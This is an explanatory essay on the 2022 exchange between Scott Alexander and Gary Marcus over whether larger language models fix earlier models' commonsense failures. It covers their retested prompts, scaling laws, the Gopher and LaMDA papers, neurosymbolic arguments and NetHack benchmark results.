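# Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus on whether bigger language models fix their predecessors' failures

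## The authors, the models and the sequence of posts

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued publicly about whether larger language models fix the mistakes of smaller ones. A language model is a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers) trained to predict the next piece of text. Marcus had published lists of everyday questions that OpenAI's models GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered with nonsense. Alexander put many of the same questions to a newer version of GPT-3, got sensible answers to most of them, and advised anyone who disliked an AI's performance to wait a year or two. Marcus replied that he could still easily find failures of the same kinds.

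Alexander and Marcus each wrote two posts, all within about a week. Their argument about particular questions reflected a deeper disagreement over research strategy. They disagreed about whether networks of roughly the GPT design would come to reason well if developers kept making them larger, or would also need something of a different kind.

### The three authors

Alexander writes Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his blog Slate Star Codex, and Marcus still calls him by the older blog's name. Alexander claimed no expertise in AI. In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, the post that began the exchange, he contrasted Marcus's doctorate in cognitive science with his own method of taking a handful of past cases and hoping that the future would look like them. A "flub" is a mistake by an AI on a task that people find trivial.

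Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and Robust.AI. He was disputing claims about neural networks before he founded either company. Advocates of these networks had argued that children's errors like *goed* for *went* could be explained without mental rules. Marcus's dissertation, which he wrote with the psychologist Steven Pinker, supported the opposite view. He calls himself a nativist, someone who holds that intelligence grows from inborn starting points, such as mechanisms for representing objects.

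Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science at the same university, has worked for decades on common sense in machines and wrote *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*. He and Marcus wrote the book *Rebooting AI* and designed many of the test questions together. Alexander addressed his posts to Marcus alone. Marcus pointed out in his first reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails*, that much of what Alexander ascribed to him was joint work, and that Davis should share the credit or the blame.

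### How a prompt becomes an answer

Users of GPT-2 or the original GPT-3 typed some text, called the prompt, and the model continued it. Marcus showed this at its best in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in The Gradient. The speaker in one prompt grew up in Athens, and the prompt broke off after the word "fluent". Although nobody had given GPT-2 a table of cities and languages, it supplied "Greek" and added a sentence about writing Greek since elementary school.

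The model works one piece of text at a time, a piece being a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every piece in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one piece, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chance enters at the picking, and a setting called temperature governs how much. If z_i is the score of piece i and T the temperature, the probability of that piece is

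p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature increases the most likely candidate's lead. If three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at T = 1, they have about 69, 26 and 5 per cent at T = 0.7. As T approaches 0, the first candidate's probability approaches 100 per cent.

Sampling settings can have a large effect on a test's result. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published 157 results that Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access to GPT-3, had produced for them. He ran nearly every prompt twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7 with some further settings. When a prompt described a dining table wider than the doorway, GPT-3's continuation at temperature 0 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. At 0.7 the host took the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. A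 prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette produced a sensible continuation at 0 and a digression on the Cremation Association of North America at 0.7. Their MIT Technology Review article on the tests, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, included the failed continuation for each of these two prompts and linked to the complete results.

One sampled answer is therefore weak evidence of how often a model gets a question right. Marcus conceded this in his reply to Alexander, saying that with so little access, he and Davis could form only "a pretty good hunch", and that no single example was sure to hold up. Alexander's evidence has the same limitation, since he printed one answer per prompt.

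A model's answer can depend on the prompt's wording as well as on chance. In one story, someone drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continued the story by saying that the drinker died. When the prompt instead began by explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered two choices, GPT-3 picked "safe". Optimists thought such cases showed that the model had the knowledge but had misread the request. Marcus and Davis thought this too generous, because users can't tell beforehand which wording will work.

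### Parameters, scale and later kinds of training

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion, 117 times as many according to Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern took GPT-3 as strong evidence for building even larger models.

Scale in this debate means parameters, training data and computing power, which need not grow together. Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 had a hundred times more input data than its predecessor, but they also put its data at 450 gigabytes, about eleven times GPT-2's 40. The hundredfold increase was in parameters.

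By 2022 the name GPT-3 covered more than one model. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran their old prompts on a version called text-davinci-002, which had undergone instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is further training that makes a language model follow requests instead of just continuing text. Reasoning models arrived after the exchange was over. These are language models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists a test of an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview, under October 2024.

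### What the scaling laws measured

Much of the confidence in larger models goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. They measured how a model's error in predicting text changes with the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

The error, which researchers call the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that really came next. A model that gave the right piece a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it; one that gave it one in a hundred scores 4.6. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve known as a power law. For size alone it has the form

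L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Under such a law every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same percentage. GPT-3, far larger than the models in the original study, still fell roughly where the curve predicted.

None of this measures reasoning. One of Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 put two trophies on a table, added another, and stopped before giving the total. GPT-2 answered five. A model can lower its loss by learning that a number belongs there, without working out which number. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued against Kaplan and colleagues that predicting words differs from comprehension, and that the curves are observations that may not hold forever.

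Gwern, from the opposite camp, also admitted that he did not know what practical abilities each further drop in the loss would bring. He was impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability that GPT-2 had barely shown and that nobody had designed into GPT-3. From this he argued for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that networks of broadly the same design keep gaining abilities as size, data and computing power grow. The hypothesis goes well beyond the loss curves because it also assumes that a falling loss will keep producing better reasoning, and Alexander and Marcus disagreed about that assumption.

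### From January 2020 to June 2022

Marcus published his essay on GPT-2 in January 2020, and The Next Web (2020) was quoting it by the 27th. He treated the model as a test of the view, which he associated with John Locke, that experience can produce intelligence with almost nothing built in. He judged that the view had so far failed the test. The following month, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) set out his preferred alternative, a hybrid system with explicit knowledge and reasoning at its centre.

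OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after the essay (Alexander says eight). Marcus and Davis published their article on GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review* on 22 August. In it, they complained that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access while making the model widely available to the media. OpenAI opened general access to GPT-3 in November 2021.

"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" followed on 10 March 2022. Deep learning, the method behind the GPT models and most other recent AI, trains neural networks with many layers. The essay's argument, the wall thesis, is that scaling deep learning improves some measures but will not by itself deliver reliable reasoning and comprehension. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay explained why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can reason as broadly as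 people do.

The June exchange began after Alexander tried to get stained-glass designs out of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's program for turning descriptions into images, and predicted that a few months of research would fix most of its mistakes. A reader called Vitor thought this naive and offered to bet. In "My Bet", Alexander explained why he accepted, using Marcus's lists for GPT-2 and GPT-3 as evidence.

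The date of that post is uncertain by a day. An unofficial index of the blog lists it under 7 June in its entry *Gary Marcus*. But Marcus replied the day after the post, and Davis and Marcus mention his reply in their report on the rerun prompts, which is dated 7 June. That would put Alexander's post on 6 June at the latest. Different time zones might explain the discrepancy, or Davis and Marcus may have added to the report after dating it.

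In his reply, Marcus agreed that the models had improved but denied that they had changed in kind. He offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day of getting access to it. Alexander declined the bet in his second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten), because he expected Marcus to win. In the same post he made five forecasts. The post was out by 11 June, when the SSC Podcast (2022) released a reading of it.

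Marcus published a second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, within days. He protested that he had never claimed to have proved anything about scaling and had offered the failures only as evidence, and he now attached probabilities to his view. Alexander then closed the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. He edited his second post to refer to evidence instead of proof, so the text now online differs from the one Marcus answered. He also said he would stop, and remarked that Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days.

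Others continued the debate. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled an email discussion that had included Davis, Pinker and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Those three and Marcus were generally more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Pinker reduced Alexander's position to a rule that each scaled-up GPT will avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis found in the one before. Alexander was less categorical and gave the scaling hypothesis close to even odds.

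Alexander claimed that the failures Marcus lists for one model keep disappearing in the next, so they give little reason to think that larger networks of the same kind will stop short of human reasoning. Marcus claimed that larger models get more answers right without acquiring a model of the world. He therefore expected the same kinds of failure to persist until researchers add something that scale does not provide, most probably the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules.

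## Alexander's case that each new model corrects the last one's failures

Alexander starts from Marcus's lists of tasks that language models failed. Later models of much the same design could do many of those tasks, so he inferred that the failures had never been good evidence of a missing ingredient, and that the next list would probably be no better evidence.

He was answering his reader Vitor, who thought that DALL-E 2 muddled its pictures because it had no internal model of the world. Vitor saw the same weakness in language models, which in his view did well only when a request left plenty of room for interpretation, as poetry does. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that arguments of this type go round in a cycle:

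1. A developer releases a new AI and shows it doing impressive things.
2. A critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails, and argues that they require true intelligence, which a mere pattern-matcher lacks.
3. Some months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does those tasks.
4. The critics find slightly harder tasks that the bigger one fails, and make the same argument about them.
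5. The cycle repeats.

The argument depends on what changes between models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI mostly just made the network larger. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote when the GPT-3 paper came out that the new model was "just a bigger GPT-2". If OpenAI had instead given GPT-3 explicit rules about counting or furniture, Marcus could have cited the improvement as support for his own programme.

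Alexander's account of the cycle is a little unfair to what Marcus concluded from the failures. In The Gradient, Marcus called GPT-2 a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, which is weaker than claiming that only true intelligence can count trophies. But in the same essay he also dismissed anything in GPT-2 that looked like genuine understanding as an illusion, so Alexander wasn't inventing an opponent.

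### The two retests

Alexander had access to what he described as an advanced and bigger version of GPT-3. He gave it, word for word, nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's essay and six that the original GPT-3 had failed in the article by Marcus and Davis. To check whether OpenAI had added the right answers by hand, he also tried a similar question for each prompt. He concluded that OpenAI hadn't, but he did not print the extra questions.

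Here are eight of the fifteen prompts in shortened form.

| Prompt | Earlier answer | Answer in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another; the total is | GPT-2: five | Three | Right |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent | GPT-2: Creole | Greek | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent | GPT-2: Spanish | Spanish (the speaker is a proud Latina) | Unclear |
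| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now | GPT-2: on an old genie in a tower in England | In my purse | Wrong |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway, so you will have to | GPT-3: remove the door, by sawing it in half | Remove the table's legs | Right |
| My clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | GPT-3: I have a lot of clothes | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
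| A lawyer due in court has stained trousers and a clean bathing suit, and decides to wear | GPT-3: the bathing suit; a bailiff escorts the lawyer in | The bathing suit, with excuses ready for the court | Half right |
| Don't buy Jack a top. He has a top. He will | GPT-3: get a top | Like a bottom | Wrong |

Alexander marked the newer model's answers to five of the nine GPT-2 prompts as plainly right: the two sums, the question about drinking hydrochloric acid, and the prompts about Mykonos and Hamburg. He was unsure about its answers to the Trenton prompt and to one about an anvil dropped on a foot, for which GPT-2 had predicted cramp and the newer model predicted bleeding. The newer model got the keys prompt wrong, as well as one in which a bottle breaks and "all the water comes out", where its answer left about a third of a litre inside. Its score was therefore five to seven out of nine,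 depending on whether the two uncertain answers count.

Alexander counted four clear successes on the six GPT-3 prompts: the table, the dry cleaner, the cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, and the lemonade stirred with a cigarette. He gave the lawyer prompt half a mark, for a total of 4.5 out of 6.

The half mark depended heavily on who was grading. The 2022 model still put the lawyer in the bathing suit, but it added that this would not normally be appropriate and suggested apologising. Alexander thought the story was obviously heading towards the bathing suit, and he withheld full credit only because the model suggested that the court might excuse it. Marcus quoted the same answer as one of the examples that still held, meaning he still counted it as a failure.

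Alexander agreed with Marcus and Davis that the model had failed the prompt about Jack's top. Marcus and Davis had taken the prompt from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. They explained in MIT Technology Review that they wanted a continuation in which Jack makes Janet take the present back. The model evidently treated the top as a piece of clothing. Alexander found this mistake funny and understandable, but gave the answer no credit.

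These scores are good evidence that many of the published failures had gone. They can't show whether the newer model was better overall, because Alexander retested only prompts that an older model had failed. As Davis and Marcus objected, such a test can detect improvement but not deterioration.

### When a wrong answer is a reasonable continuation

Alexander also disputed some of the failures counted against the models, because the most likely continuation of a sentence may not be the answer the tester has in mind. Marcus expected someone who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, to speak fluent English. But native English speakers in America don't usually tell each other that they speak English. Someone who mentions growing up in Trenton and then says they are fluent in a language probably means one other than English, and Alexander said he would have guessed Spanish, as the model did.

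To test this, Alexander made the puzzle more explicit. When the prompt said that someone grew up in Trenton and asked for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. He also argued that "My keys are now" suggests to most readers that the keys have moved, because there would otherwise be no reason to say "now". He rewrote that prompt so that someone leaves keys on a table in a bar, and the model predicted that they would be gone by morning. The model placed the keys on the table in the bar only when he set the problem out as a question and an answer.

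Surge AI, a company that evaluates language models for their developers, tried five of the disputed prompts on people. It gave fifteen of its workers the lawyer prompt, cut off just before the choice of clothes. Six put the lawyer in the bathing suit, seven chose trousers, and two avoided the question. A third of the answers about Mykonos, Hamburg and Trenton named something other than the obvious language. Half of the answers about the keys placed them somewhere other than the pub.

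The company declared GPT-3 the winner each time, which was generous. Several of the people who chose the bathing suit were plainly joking, and their jokes worked because they knew how a court would react. One writer hoped the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt. In the original GPT-3's version, a bailiff escorted the lawyer into the courtroom as if nothing were odd. The sentences after the choice of clothes are therefore a better test of understanding than the choice itself. The 2022 model had improved on that test, since its output reflected that the clothes were wrong for court.

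The defence also weakens Alexander's main argument. GPT-2 had answered "Spanish" for Trenton too. If that answer was reasonable in 2022, it was reasonable in 2020. In that case Marcus was wrong to call it a failure, but the newer model didn't correct anything. The upper score of seven out of nine therefore includes a prompt on which both models named the same language. Alexander's two attempts at rewording the keys prompt also fit Marcus and Davis's complaint about unpredictable wording rather well.

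Some of the older models' answers are wrong on any sensible reading of the prompt. Two trophies and another do not make five, and grape juice does not kill a person with a cold. The case for improvement is strongest on prompts like these, where Marcus and Alexander would both mark the old answer wrong and the new one right.

### ELIZA 2.0

Alexander said several times that Marcus might be right, and that GPTs might still be at least one scientific revolution away from true intelligence. He suspected otherwise, but he didn't think his post proved it.

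Alexander illustrated this with ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked almost entirely by matching keywords. In his GPT-2 essay, Marcus had written that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and merely had a larger database. Alexander imagined complaining that ELIZA couldn't keep track of a conversation. If he said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, it would say "Hello" back and start again. He then imagined someone releasing ELIZA 2.0 a year later, which would ask why he was greeting it now. It might even have learned to do this without anyone programming it in response to his complaint. He could still fairly say that the new chatbot had nothing like human intelligence.

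A program can pass every item on a critic's list and still lack the quality the critic had in mind. Alexander complained that Marcus's examples did not identify that quality. If GPTs lack something, a failure that disappears in the next version was a bad example of it, and Marcus needed a better one.

The concession limits Alexander's own evidence just as much, because by his own account newer models would correct earlier failures whether GPTs were on the way to intelligence or were merely better ELIZAs.

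### The size of the brain and the imagined benchmark

In his second post Alexander asked why anyone should expect the improvements to stop before models reached human level. He began with size, noting that GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly a hundred billion. For the human brain he gave a figure of 100 trillion, which he called irresponsible because brains and artificial networks don't correspond closely enough for anyone to make the calculation.

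By the irresponsible estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned badly. GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller than a brain and reasoned noticeably better, though still far below human level. Alexander did not see how anyone could look at this progression and conclude that no such model would ever match a brain. He added that he was not claiming a brain-sized GPT would definitely reason as well as a brain.

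Alexander had rounded the models' sizes. The supposed size of a brain is about 67,000 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and about 570 times GPT-3's 175 billion. Getting from GPT-2 to that size takes nearly five tenfold increases, and GPT-3 had completed about two of them, so most of the increase was still beyond any model he could test.

Alexander then imagined an ideal benchmark containing every reasoning problem that one might put to a human. If GPT-2 got 20 per cent of them right and GPT-3 got 40 per cent, he did not see how Marcus could rule out that some later GPT, perhaps the fifth or the tenth, would get 100 per cent. Marcus agreed that each generation solved more problems than the last, and according to Alexander, Marcus could not name any specific kind of reasoning problem that GPTs would never solve.

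Nobody had measured these percentages. (Marcus did have a pilot benchmark, on which GPT-2 scored about 20.6 per cent, but it was a small collection of questions and nothing like the ideal test.) The invented numbers are still useful, because they show how little two scores determine. Each of the following rules fits 20 and 40 exactly:

| Rule for the next generations | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 | In the long run |
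|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each generation gains another 20 points | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Each generation removes a quarter of the remaining errors | 55% | 66% | 75% | Approaches 100% |
| Each gain is half the previous one | 50% | 55% | 57.5% | Approaches 60% |

The last rule shows that steady improvement is compatible with a permanent ceiling, since every new model improves on its predecessor but none gets past 60 per cent. Alexander asked only whether 100 per cent might be possible. The example works for that purpose because two rising scores give no reason to believe in a ceiling, though they give no reason to rule one out either.

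### World models as the deepest layer of pattern-matching

Marcus answered that the ceiling exists because the models can't model the world. Alexander understood his reasoning roughly as follows: GPT makes ridiculous mistakes that anyone who could model the world would never make, so GPT cannot model the world. In this view, even if GPT had enough data to answer every question correctly, it would work like a giant lookup table, which stores answers instead of working them out.

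Alexander doubted that people have world models in the sense this requires. He thought they have messy habits of thought that at best approximate a consistent model. He put Marcus's questions to one five-year-old, who got 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63 per cent. He argued that adults make similar mistakes when they aren't concentrating, and described a dream in which his bride missed the wedding and he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which seemed sensible to him at the time.

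He also drew on the psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. Scott Alexander concluded that people acquire abstract reasoning from their culture and build it out of weaker abilities.

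That conclusion is reasonable for formal logic, but it is less clear that the interviews show anything about world models. When Luria said that Germany has no camels and asked whether a particular German city had any, another answer was that a village would probably have no room for them. The speaker ignored the logical form of the question but drew on a sound idea of what villages are like. Marcus thinks GPT lacks that kind of knowledge.

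Alexander used these cases to build a theory of how world-modelling arises. He proposed that the brain begins by predicting patterns and, to predict them better, forms further layers of more abstract patterns. Some of the deepest layers end up working like logic or like a model of the world. In his view, pattern-matching develops into world-modelling when a system has enough capacity and experience. He read Marcus as treating world-modelling as a separate faculty with its own machinery.

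Alexander offered two biological reasons for preferring his version. When one part of the brain dies, another can often take over its work, which suggests that the parts are less specialised than they look. Humans and chimpanzees have also been separate for only about five million years, which he argued was long enough for evolution to enlarge the brain but not to invent a fundamentally new design. He granted that brains have a good deal built in and that the design may have changed a little.

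GPT-3 seemed to fit the pattern. Its developers reported that it could do three-digit arithmetic and unscramble words, which nobody had programmed it to do. But Alexander acknowledged that he and Marcus were both guessing at what went on inside the network from the problems it could and couldn't solve. Testing Alexander's theory properly would require evidence about the network's internal representations, which neither of them had.

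Alexander also argued that, even if the theory was wrong, language models might become powerful while working quite unlike human minds. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a grandmaster at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion, could not even play checkers. Alexander concluded that people had repeatedly underestimated how much machines could do without general intelligence. This argument lets him keep expecting models to improve, but without the claim that they will improve by coming to reason as people do.

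### What two generations can support

Alexander had less evidence than his phrase "each new model" suggests, because he ran both retests on the same 2022 model. He compared it with GPT-2 in the first and with the original GPT-3 in the second. When Davis and Marcus ran the lawyer prompt on text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, they got an answer whose first 15 words were almost identical to Alexander's. He was probably using the same model, and if so, some of the improvement may have come from the tuning rather than from size.

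Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two hypotheses, makes it easier to see how far such evidence should move anyone. Here one hypothesis is that scale is enough and the other is that GPTs lack something essential:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if scale is enough) / P(evidence if something is missing)

Both hypotheses predict that a small model will make silly mistakes, so the likelihood ratio for Marcus's lists is close to one and the lists should hardly change the odds. This was Alexander's point against Marcus. But ELIZA 2.0 shows that corrections are also fairly likely on both hypotheses. Suppose their probability is 0.9 if scale is enough and 0.6 if something is missing. Someone who began at even odds should then move to a 60 per cent probability that scale is enough. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result is close to the near-even odds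 that Alexander gave.

Better data existed at the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes, and eight points can show whether a curve is bending, which two points can't. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used those scores to project the scores of larger models, but warned that such projections don't follow directly from the scaling laws.

Alexander later examined a much more careful extrapolation in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train a machine with human-level abilities, using the brain as one of her guides, and then calculated when developers could afford it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In Alexander's view, her assumption that progress would follow computing power had proved right, and the scaling laws had mostly held. He still thought her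 date was about twenty years too late, but that is also a forecast, because nobody had built such a machine when he wrote.

Alexander traced most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the true figure was about 200 per cent. With some smaller errors in the same direction, she had forecast that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to about 140,000-fold instead of about 600-fold. Alexander's own comparison with the brain in 2022 counted only parameters, so it left out algorithmic progress, the main source of Cotra's error.

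## Marcus's case that scale alone cannot supply reasoning

Marcus agreed that larger models answer more questions correctly, but he doubted that scaling would ever produce reliable reasoning. He had given his reasons in his Nautilus essay three months before Alexander's first post.

In that essay he described deep learning as a technique for recognising patterns, at its best when rough results are good enough. His phone found an unlabelled photograph of a rabbit because it looked like other photographs of rabbits. Missing it would have done no harm, but errors matter more in a driverless car. Marcus described a Tesla that met a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the human driver had to take over. More training data would cover more such scenes, but new ones would keep occurring. On this view, a system that works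 by resemblance will go on making occasional absurd errors however much data it is trained on.

Besides objecting that the scaling laws measure word prediction and not comprehension, Marcus compared them with Moore's law, a trend in the production of computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Both points are fair reasons to distrust a forecast, but neither gives a reason to expect the improvement to stop soon. To support that expectation, Marcus cited two recent papers, one from DeepMind and one from its sister company Google.

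### What the Gopher and LaMDA papers found

Marcus wrote that in models even larger than GPT-3, scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He cited *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which describes six DeepMind models ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. DeepMind trained all six on the same amount of text from the same collection, so the comparison isolates the effect of a larger network and the extra computing power needed to train it.

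Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher scored more than 25 per cent higher on 79 of them, higher by a smaller margin on 57, and no higher on the other 16. The results on Marcus's four measures were mixed.

| Measure | What happened as the models grew | Support for Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics and logic gained less than most subjects, and on some tasks, including high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model | Strong |
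| Common sense | Scores rose on all four tests, but modestly, and stayed well below human scores | Partial |
| Truthfulness | On the TruthfulQA test, with ten solved examples in the prompt, scores were 22.0% at 1.4 billion parameters, 22.9% at 7.1 billion and 43.7% at 280 billion | None |
| Toxicity | Larger models continued toxic prompts more toxically, but were no more toxic without a prompt and were better at recognising toxic text | Partial |

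Rae and colleagues agreed with Marcus almost completely about reasoning. They thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems. Marcus was right about the truthfulness of older models, since larger versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done worse on TruthfulQA than smaller ones. But the paper he cited reported that larger models in the Gopher family did better.

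A fact-checking test in the same paper suits his argument better. The models had to sort claims into true, false and undecidable from the available information. Larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but beyond about a billion parameters they stopped improving at telling false claims from undecidable ones. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models had learned more facts without coming to understand misinformation more deeply. Marcus similarly says that larger models get more answers right without comprehension.

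The second paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), describes a family of Google models designed for conversation. Marcus summarised it as concluding that larger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy, which is half right. Size alone made the models' replies more sensible, specific and interesting, and hardly affected their safety. But it did improve what the paper calls groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, this is the percentage whose claims authoritative sources support. Even in the larger models, it stayed far below the level of people who could look things up.

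Other methods helped more than size. Thoppilan and colleagues trained the models further on examples that people had labelled, and let them consult a search system, a calculator and a translator. The full system reached 73.2 per cent groundedness. Thoppilan and colleagues also argued that size could never be enough for some questions. The tennis player Rafael Nadal's age, for example, changes every year, so a model that has memorised more old text will not necessarily get it right. This is a good argument against relying on scale alone, though it concerns knowledge rather than reasoning.

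### Variables, operations and bindings

Marcus wanted to add symbol manipulation, which is computation by explicit rules over variables, as in algebra or ordinary software. A symbol is a pattern that stands for something, as the binary number 01000001 stands for the letter A in the standard code for text. Neural networks already convert each word into its own list of numbers, and Marcus thought these lists looked remarkably like symbols. But he distinguished having symbols from processing them algebraically, and he wanted to add the processing.

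His example in Nautilus was a piece of school algebra. Algebra has variables, such as x and y, and operations, such as addition. It also has bindings, which give a variable a value for the purpose of a calculation. Take the rule

x = y + 2

and bind y to 12. Carrying out the addition gives x = 14. The rule doesn't depend on the number 12. If y is 7,000,003, the same steps give 7,000,005, even if nobody has ever done that sum before. The copy command in a word processor is general in the same way, since it works on any passage of any document.

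A network that learns from examples might learn the rule, or only which answers tend to go with which questions. The two are hard to tell apart on questions similar to its examples. Marcus expected a system without the rule to make mistakes on less similar questions, because it can rely only on resemblance. He cited research by Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues on how the frequency of terms in the training text affects a model's reasoning. If a model adds common numbers more accurately than rare ones, it can't be applying a rule that treats all numbers alike.

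Marcus accepts that people can build neural networks that manipulate symbols. He and Alexander disagree about whether a network would come to do this just by learning to predict text. Alexander thought something like logic would form in the deepest layers of a large enough network, while Marcus thought researchers would probably have to build it in.

Marcus does not want to go back to symbols alone either, because purely symbolic programs have been poor at recognising images and speech. He used spell-checking to show why he wants to combine symbolic rules with learning from data. Programmers once wrote rules for people's mistakes, such as swapping two neighbouring letters. A search engine can instead learn from its records that people who type "teh book" often search next for "the book". But Google also corrected "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", and Davis pointed out that probably no user had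 ever typed that misspelling. Marcus concluded that a good spell-checker needs both methods.

Marcus favored neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. His examples included AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which used a neural network together with a symbolic search through possible moves. He preferred such hybrids partly because people have already written down much of what they know in symbolic form, and it seemed wasteful to make a machine learn it all again from scratch. Symbolic programs are also more reliable at arithmetic, and engineers can check some of them by formal proof. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, disagreed. According to Marcus, Hinton told European Union leaders that spending more money on symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake".

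### NetHack in 2021 and since

Marcus's main evidence that symbols could still beat neural networks came from NetHack, a dungeon game released in 1987. The player descends through about 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out, and a single death ends the game. The dungeon changes every game, so nobody can win by memorising the map. Marcus suspected that the neural networks lost because these changes force a player to reason about unfamiliar arrangements of objects and monsters.

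Marcus reported that a purely symbolic system beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 in the 2021 NetHack contest. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, shows that the best symbolic program's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. But that neural entry was a hybrid in which hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a neural network controlled only the fighting. Entries that relied more on neural networks did worse still.

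The contest is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the winning program's developers had worked out its strategies themselves and written them in by hand. The program ate fresh corpses until it was full, then relied on stored food, and prayed only when it was fainting from hunger and at least 500 turns had passed since its last prayer. Hambro and colleagues thought that symbolic programs had won partly because their developers could easily build in their knowledge of the game, whereas nobody was sure how to give a neural network the contents of a NetHack guide. Even the winner's median score was only just above beginner level, and no entry came close to completing the game.

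The contest didn't test scale either. The neural entries were not language models, and one of the networks offered to teams as a starting point needed less than a day of training on a single graphics card. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) came closer to testing scale in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, which supports Marcus better than the contest does. They recorded the winning program's games, along with the strategy it was using at each moment, and trained neural networks on the recordings. Their best network beat earlier ones, but they found that scaling alone could not close the gap with the best symbolic programs.

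Language models had NetHack guides in their training data, but at first this hardly helped them play. Davide Paglieri and colleagues included NetHack in *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models. Its NetHack score uses the depth reached and the experience gained to estimate how often a human player who had got that far would go on to win. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average, 1.57 per cent over five games. The best single game, by a Google model, reached only the third level of the dungeon.

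By 2026 the best game on the BALROG leaderboard had scored 20.61 per cent, according to *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It was the best of five attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fox and colleagues got further by giving GPT-5.6 programming tools and a complete, searchable record of its play. Its best first game scored 25.7 per cent. When they let it play five games in a row and keep the record throughout, its best score rose to 40.8 per cent. In those runs, however, it played the same dungeon each time, which removes some of the novelty that Marcus thought made the game hard.

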